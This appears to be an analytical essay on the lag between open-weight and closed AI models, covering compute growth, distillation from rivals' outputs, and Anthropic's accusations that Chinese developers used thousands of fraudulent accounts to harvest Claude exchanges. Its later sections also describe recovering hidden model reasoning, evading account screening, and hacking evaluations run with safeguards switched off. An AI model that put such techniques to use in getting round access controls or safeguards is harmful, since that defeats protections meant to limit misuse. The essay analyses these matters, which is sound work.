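The score gap can shrink because scores near the ceiling barely change. Between the fifth and tenth years, the leader improves by only 0.11 because it has little error left to remove. A follower can then be five years behind and still get most of the same questions right.

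Which number matters depends on the use. A user who needs an error below 0.5 waits 20 months for the leader and 39 for the follower. A user who needs an error below 0.1 waits five and a half years for the leader and nearly eleven for the follower. More demanding users depend on the leader for longer, though the follower eventually meets their needs too. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about chip export controls, which by such measures delay a rival but don't stop it permanently.

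### Have followers' budgets kept up?

Open developers can't have fallen behind as fast as the follower in this example. At that rate, the lag would have grown by about 20 months between January 2023 and May 2026, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports two average lags that differ by one month, which it calls a slight widening. On the slope given earlier, the ECI gap would also have grown by almost 9 points a year, but Epoch AI's two average gaps differ by only one point.

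If the lag stays constant, the follower's effective compute must be growing as fast as the leader's. If the lag grows by two months a year while the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the follower's must still grow about 9.6-fold a year. So the roughly constant lag suggests that the best open developers have nearly kept pace. The evidence is weaker if one trusts private benchmarks, on which *How far behind are open models?* finds a longer lag that has grown since early 2025.

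Open models can keep pace as a group even if no single company does, because each time one company slowed down, another took its place. The best open model came from Meta in mid-2024, from DeepSeek in early 2025 and from Moonshot in mid-2026.

An Epoch AI analysis of data up to January 2025 found that the compute used to train the largest language models had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere since late 2021. If better algorithms also tripled effective compute each year on both sides, China's lag should have grown by a little over two months a year. Another way of fitting the same data gives growth rates of 3.5-fold in China and 4.3-fold elsewhere, in which case the lag should grow by only one month a year.

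Based on the main trend, Chinese developers in January 2025 would have needed two more years to reach the training compute that others already had. But DeepSeek released R1 that month, and Chinese open models passed the best closed model of that time within about seven months. The gap in compute for final training runs therefore greatly overstates how far behind Chinese developers were.

More recently, open models have also improved with only a small increase in training compute. According to Epoch AI, the leading open models released between May 2025 and January 2026 were all trained with between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The best score among them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 142 to 148 over those eight months, and the increase in compute explains only about 40% of that gain. The rest must have come from better methods and data, including whatever these developers learned from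 closed models.

Compute for the leaders' best models hasn't grown as fast as compute for the largest training runs either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier. That is growth of only 1.6-fold a year. Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5 but scored lower. So open developers may have kept up partly because the compute used for the best closed models wasn't growing fivefold a year. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and none of these estimates include compute used for experiments.

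Ho also noted for Epoch AI that the difference in training compute between open and closed models had grown, though not dramatically. If the lag has stayed roughly constant anyway, followers must be making up the difference with efficiency gains that the leaders don't share. If the leaders' compute grows 4.8-fold a year and the followers' 2.9-fold, followers need an extra gain of about 1.7-fold a year, or 4.5-fold over three years. Copying could plausibly provide that much once, but after followers have copied everything useful, the lag would start to grow again unless their budgets grew faster.

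### Which abilities have a ceiling

Chess is the clearest example of an ability with a ceiling, at least against human opponents. A computer beating the world champion was once a sensation, and now a cheap phone can do it. Making a program even stronger has no value against a human. The extra strength can still decide a game against another program, so even in chess a large budget may buy a lasting advantage over rivals.

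Some dangerous abilities may resemble chess against a human, where a player needs only enough skill to win. Reproducing a known software vulnerability or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure takes a certain level of skill, and Fogelson and colleagues note that more skill may add little to the harm. Followers eventually reach that level, so the leader's budget affects only how much time others have to prepare. However, the number of targets an attacker can handle at once has no obvious limit.

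Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same AI models. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. As models approach a 100% success rate on tasks of that length, this engineer has less and less reason to pay for the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so the best model keeps its advantage for this engineer.

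Suppose that a task consists of $n$ independent steps and the model fails each with probability $\varepsilon$. The longest task that it completes with probability $q$ is then

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, so halving the error doubles the length. If both developers in the earlier example start with a 1% chance of failure per step, each can complete tasks of 69 steps half the time. After ten years, the follower manages about 590 steps and the leader about 4,500. Their success rates on a single step differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

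Fogelson and colleagues also apply the theory to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. They assume that the task length at which the best models succeed half the time doubles every seven months, and compare these models with those of a developer whose budget stays at the level of GPT-4's. In their projections, the gap in success rate peaks at about 10 percentage points in 2025 for four-minute tasks, 34 points in late 2026 for one-hour tasks, and 47 points around the start of 2028 for four-hour tasks. They call these curves stylised estimates, so the dates mean little, but the pattern suggests that followers will look worst on tasks of a length that the best models have only recently become able to complete.

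Task length may have a practical ceiling too, because many jobs have a natural length. A company that needs its monthly accounts done gains nothing from a model that could work alone for ten years. Also, under the formula, one failed step ruins the task, but a model that corrects its mistakes could complete much longer tasks with the same error rate.

In direct competition, the leader can benefit from even a tiny advantage. If a government awards a whole contract to the developer of the best model, the second-best developer gets nothing, however close its score. Attackers and defenders in computer security also compete directly, although attack and defense are different skills and may improve at different rates.

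Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue an especially important measure, because the leaders can keep increasing their budgets only if better models bring in enough money. If most customers need only a certain level of capability, open models will eventually reach it, and the leaders will have less reason to keep spending more on training. The difference in compute would then shrink, which would shorten the lag. If customers keep paying for longer and harder tasks, the leaders can keep outspending open developers.

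## How far can training on a rival's outputs replace compute?

Open models lag behind closed ones by less than we would expect from a tenfold difference in compute. Distillation, which means training on closed models' outputs, could explain this on its own if it made a follower's compute about four times as effective. This can now be tested because closed models have recently begun refusing certain kinds of request, so followers can't train on their answers to those requests.

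### From a rival's answers to a trained model

Suppose a developer wants its model to repair faulty software. It collects tens of thousands of faulty programs and asks a stronger model, the teacher, to fix them. It saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if the service shows it. Then it filters them, for example by running each repaired program and discarding those that still fail. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers. It adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

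$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to that token. Models learn from ordinary text in the same way. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the word "distillation" inaccurate for this kind of training. In the original technique, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain much more information than the one token the teacher picks.

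Finally, the student learns from its own attempts at tasks through reinforcement learning. A student that solves only one task in 10,000 produces almost no successes to reinforce, so fine-tuning that first raises the rate to one in ten makes this stage far more productive.

Distillation favours followers more clearly than other kinds of copying do. A published method such as GRPO helps leaders as well as followers, whereas a million answers from Claude are of little use to a developer whose own model is already better. Those answers teach particular skills but don't explain how Anthropic trained Claude. Ho considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers short of compute could keep up. Unlike a published method, it depends on continued access, because the student model needs new outputs whenever the teacher model improves, and Anthropic can close the account that supplies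 them.

### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Ho compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA's science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
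| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. After correcting for lucky guesses, the smallest student kept about a fifth of R1's GPQA score, while the 32B model kept four-fifths. A small model can apparently learn how to work through a problem but can't store all the facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Ho also treats as distilled, are also weak on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

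The estimated saving therefore depends on the test. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. He distrusts these figures because they vary so much. The student models also started from models that Alibaba had already pretrained, so the experiment shows how little compute a developer needs to add reasoning to a good base model, but not that the developer can do without one.

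For broader evidence, Ho cites Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2 that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and therefore about a sixth of the training compute. But Ai2 combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another hint is that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 probably has several times as many parameters.

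Ho tentatively estimates from these examples that training on a rival's outputs reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. The next table applies the earlier formula to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

| Saving from distillation | Remaining compute ratio | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10.2 |
| twofold | 5 | 7.1 |
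| threefold | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| fourfold | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| sixfold | 1.7 | 2.3 |

A threefold or fourfold saving would bring the predicted lag close to the measured one. Even the upper bound from Olmo 3 would leave a lag of more than two months.

The outputs cost very little. According to Ho, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025.

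### Anthropic's accusations

The figure for MiniMax is based on *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use anywhere. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes every exchange was as long as Ho's estimate implies MiniMax's were.

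| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe wording | 1 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | 100 billion |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for only 1% of the exchanges. Its billion tokens would be about a quarter of what it takes to distil R1. If DeepSeek collected nothing more from Claude, Claude's outputs can't explain much of its progress. But Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and DeepSeek may have also trained on other models' outputs.

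Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions. It matched technical data about the requests to the companies' infrastructure and, for Moonshot, to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies saw the same actors on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, followers start copying almost as soon as a better model is available, and most of the remaining delay comes from their own training.

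Anthropic also claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on such copying. Its evidence for this is much weaker, because counts of exchanges measure how much data the companies collected, not how much the data improved their models. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason for tighter export controls on chips.

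Anthropic later told the US Senate that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). By September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The roughly twelvefold increase since Anthropic's February statement may reflect more copying or better detection.

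After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said officials had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 and built an internal platform for copying American models, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. He didn't publish the information. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

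None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and attributed it to the company's own changes to the model's architecture. Distillation and the architecture changes could both have contributed, since a more efficient architecture helps mostly during pretraining and distillation helps mostly afterwards.

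China's commerce ministry said that there was no evidence for the accusations and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between American and Chinese releases, according to a translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out, so Moonshot can't have built the whole model around Fable's outputs. But five weeks is long enough to collect answers and fine-tune an already pretrained model.

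### What a follower still has to do itself

Lambert and Brand don't dispute that Chinese developers train on closed models' outputs, but they think this helps less than many people assume. Brand says developers use the outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which is also where some open models learn to introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert thinks a million recorded tasks from Claude or GPT would once have taken a developer much closer to the frontier. But developers now get more of their models' ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.

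Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a strong model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert replies that this would be far too expensive. He recalls a run at Thinking Machines with 20 to 40 million attempts. If grading each one cost $1, the total would be $20 million to $40 million, about what DeepSeek may have paid for V4-Pro's entire final run. A large closed model would also be slow, and might grade no better than a small model trained for the job.

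Both seem partly right, judging by Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, as Thompson supposes, but all the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cover less than 1% of the attempts in a run of that size. Outside graders probably help most with a small number of tasks that a computer can't check.

The strongest model may not be the best teacher. Lambert says the best open dataset of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model. Many researchers have tried to improve on it by generating the examples with a stronger model, and failed. He suspects that the examples have to suit the student model's earlier training, but the question is unsettled. If he is right, a company that loses access to the newest Claude may lose less than the difference in benchmark scores suggests.

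Lambert estimates that distillation gains a follower a few months in a specific field. At 15-fold annual growth, three months corresponds to a twofold saving in compute. Ho's estimate is higher, at several-fold, and applies to a broad range of abilities. Distillation could explain most of the difference between the predicted and measured lags if Ho is right, but only some of it, in some fields, if Lambert is. Neither estimate comes from a controlled experiment on a leading model, which would require training the same model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without. Brand doubts that a company will ever publish such a comparison, because the company would have to reveal how it got the data.

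Lambert and Brand also argue that if a rival's outputs were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 or GLM by training on those models' answers. This shows only that distillation isn't sufficient. A company with Moonshot's chips and engineers may gain much more from the same data than one without them.

### Kimi K3's weakness at hacking

Kimi K3 seemed to have the sort of gap between skills that copying might leave. In blind comparisons, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week after its release, a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind at hacking.

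The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The first stages include reproducing a crash, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses. The institutes also used "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network from AISI's earlier comparison. Some details in this table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

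| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into a full attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Bad luck is unlikely to explain why K3 completed no full attacks on the 41 flaws in the second row. If it could complete a full attack on 7% of such flaws, it would fail on all 41 only about one time in 20.

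The Decoder, a news site, suggests that distillation may be responsible, though the institutes don't mention it. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a dataset collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming but few attacks. The institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models and so saw abilities that ordinary customers, and therefore copiers, could hardly reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It says that safeguards greatly reduce the ability of Fable and Mythos models to carry out harmful hacking tasks, and that one case of illicit distillation involved a model of that class.

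Several other explanations fit the results about as well. The simplest is that K3 was a few months behind in everything and that hard tests show this most clearly. Closed models had made an unusually large jump in hacking in April 2026, so an open model with an ordinary lag would still have looked weak in July. Any weaker model would also be more likely to fail at the last stage of an attack than at the first. Hacking wasn't K3's only weakness, since Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

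Moonshot may also have given K3 little practice at hacking. The leaders had no stronger model to copy this skill from, so they had to develop it themselves. A follower that built millions of practice tasks for ordinary programming but few for attacks would end up with a model much like K3, whether or not it had used Claude's outputs.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, favours another explanation, that open models are worse at applying their skills in unfamiliar situations. He infers this because they trail further on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks. This weakness could explain the network attack, but it explains ExploitBench less well, because V8 is a familiar public program and each task starts from a known flaw.

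Finally, the test conditions may have led the institutes to underestimate K3. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They stopped each network attack at 100 million tokens, and K3 tends to use many. AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. A higher limit might have let K3 complete more of the network attacks, but the evaluation doesn't show whether it would have helped on ExploitBench.

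A better comparison would use older closed models. On the ECI, K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. If those two, with their safeguards off, also did much better than K3 on ExploitBench, K3 would have a specific gap in hacking. If they scored about the same as K3, then K3 would just be behind overall. The headline comparison with the most capable American models can't distinguish these cases.

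### How closed developers can cut off the supply

**Hiding a model's reasoning** deprives rivals of some of the most useful training data. R1 was easy to distil partly because DeepSeek showed its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning since o1. But hiding it may not be enough, because researchers from seven institutions found a way to recover hidden reasoning from several closed models. They also saw behaviour in Kimi models and GLM-5.2 consistent with training on such text, though one of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, stressed in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that they had no proof.

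**Screening accounts** makes copying slower and more expensive. Anthropic has tightened checks on the types of account that copiers most often misused, looks for coordinated patterns across accounts, and shares what it finds with other developers and cloud providers. No single request is enough to identify a copier, because a question written for distillation can look just like a customer's. Stricter detection will therefore also catch some businesses that send many similar requests for ordinary reasons. Anthropic is also working on ways to make its outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Uren is pessimistic about such efforts, as the title of *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) shows.

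Governments can punish copying that companies fail to prevent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. Kratsios distinguishes covert, industrial-scale copying from the legitimate use of distillation to make smaller models. Semafor's technology editor says in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that software can't be stopped at the border. However, if Moonshot were put on the Entity List, it could lose access to chips and cloud services. It would then fall further behind for lack of compute, even if it copied as much as before.

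**Withholding the model** is the most reliable defence. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra more widely, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full hacking abilities. Blocking one kind of request costs much less revenue than withholding a whole model. If holding a model back cut Anthropic's sales by 5% for three months, it would lose about $800 million at its August rate, more than MiniMax and Z.ai together were spending on compute per year in 2025.

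Withholding a whole model also doesn't lengthen the lag between release dates. Suppose Anthropic delays a model by three months. A follower that depends entirely on copying has to start three months later, so the lag stays the same, while one that doesn't copy releases its model on the same day as before, so the lag shrinks by three months. A delay can lengthen the lag only if we measure it from the date the closed model first had the ability. For Mythos Preview, the best available date is probably its launch to partners on 7 April 2026.

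These defences also work badly if only some companies use them. Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy, according to a person quoted by The Business Times. A slightly weaker teacher may be nearly as good, since Meta's Muse Spark was only about two months behind the closed frontier when it came out. Developers can also distil from open models. Once a company has published the weights of a model trained on Claude's answers, others can train on that model's outputs without an Anthropic account.

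### Does withholding lengthen the lag?

If distillation matters a lot, open models should take longer to match abilities that closed developers withhold. Suppose it makes a follower's compute go four times as far for general ability but doesn't help with hacking. By the earlier table, open models would lag by about four months in general ability and ten in hacking.

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 months in general capability in the first five months of 2026, and by 6 to 7 months in hacking in October. The difference is in the predicted direction but less than half the predicted size. Some shortfall is expected, because hacking draws on ordinary programming, which closed models still do for anyone. But the difference may not be real, because the general lag is 6 months under Epoch AI's stricter rule, almost the same as the hacking lag.

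AISI's finding that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025 does not necessarily contradict the prediction. The open models AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had caught up with closed models released before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The open models' developers could have trained on outputs from public versions of those closed models, at least for requests that the safeguards let through.

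Mythos Preview is a better test, but the result isn't known yet. Three months after its launch, K3 was still far behind the best American models. By early December 2026, eight months after the launch, no independent test seems to have shown an open model matching Mythos Preview at hacking. The wait is already longer than the 4 to 7 months AISI found for earlier models. But scaling01 had forecast that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview's general capability, so a long wait was likely anyway. Copying matters only to the extent that matching its hacking ability takes longer than matching its other abilities. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, too recently to tell.

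By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, so it had at least some of the skill that K3 lacked on ExploitBench. This counts against a strong version of the idea, in which blocking a closed model's outputs prevents rivals from building that skill.

Later comparisons will be harder to interpret because Tencent and Moonshot now limit their models' hacking abilities. A longer lag could reflect those limits as well as a lack of data to copy. The same problem would affect a comparison in biology, where AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was effective, though fine-tuning might undo it.

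The most direct evidence is a Reuters report, carried by The Business Times in late November, that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Both claims come from unnamed sources, and a company that is late has reason to blame its rivals. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and training at a new scale often causes delays.

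A new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, but it probably didn't cause the delay up to that point, since operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. It could matter far more later, because Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If Moonshot is right, copying can't make up for losing most of the company's chips. The sources give no such figure for the safeguards.

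In Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that safeguards against distillation slow the training after pretraining, and so slow the smaller updates between flagship models. He says a shortage of compute slows the pretraining of the flagships. Any effect of losing access to a rival's outputs should therefore be easier to see in updates such as GLM-5.4. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.4 about three months after GLM-5.3. Chan's account would predict the longer second interval, though the change is small and there are only two intervals to compare.
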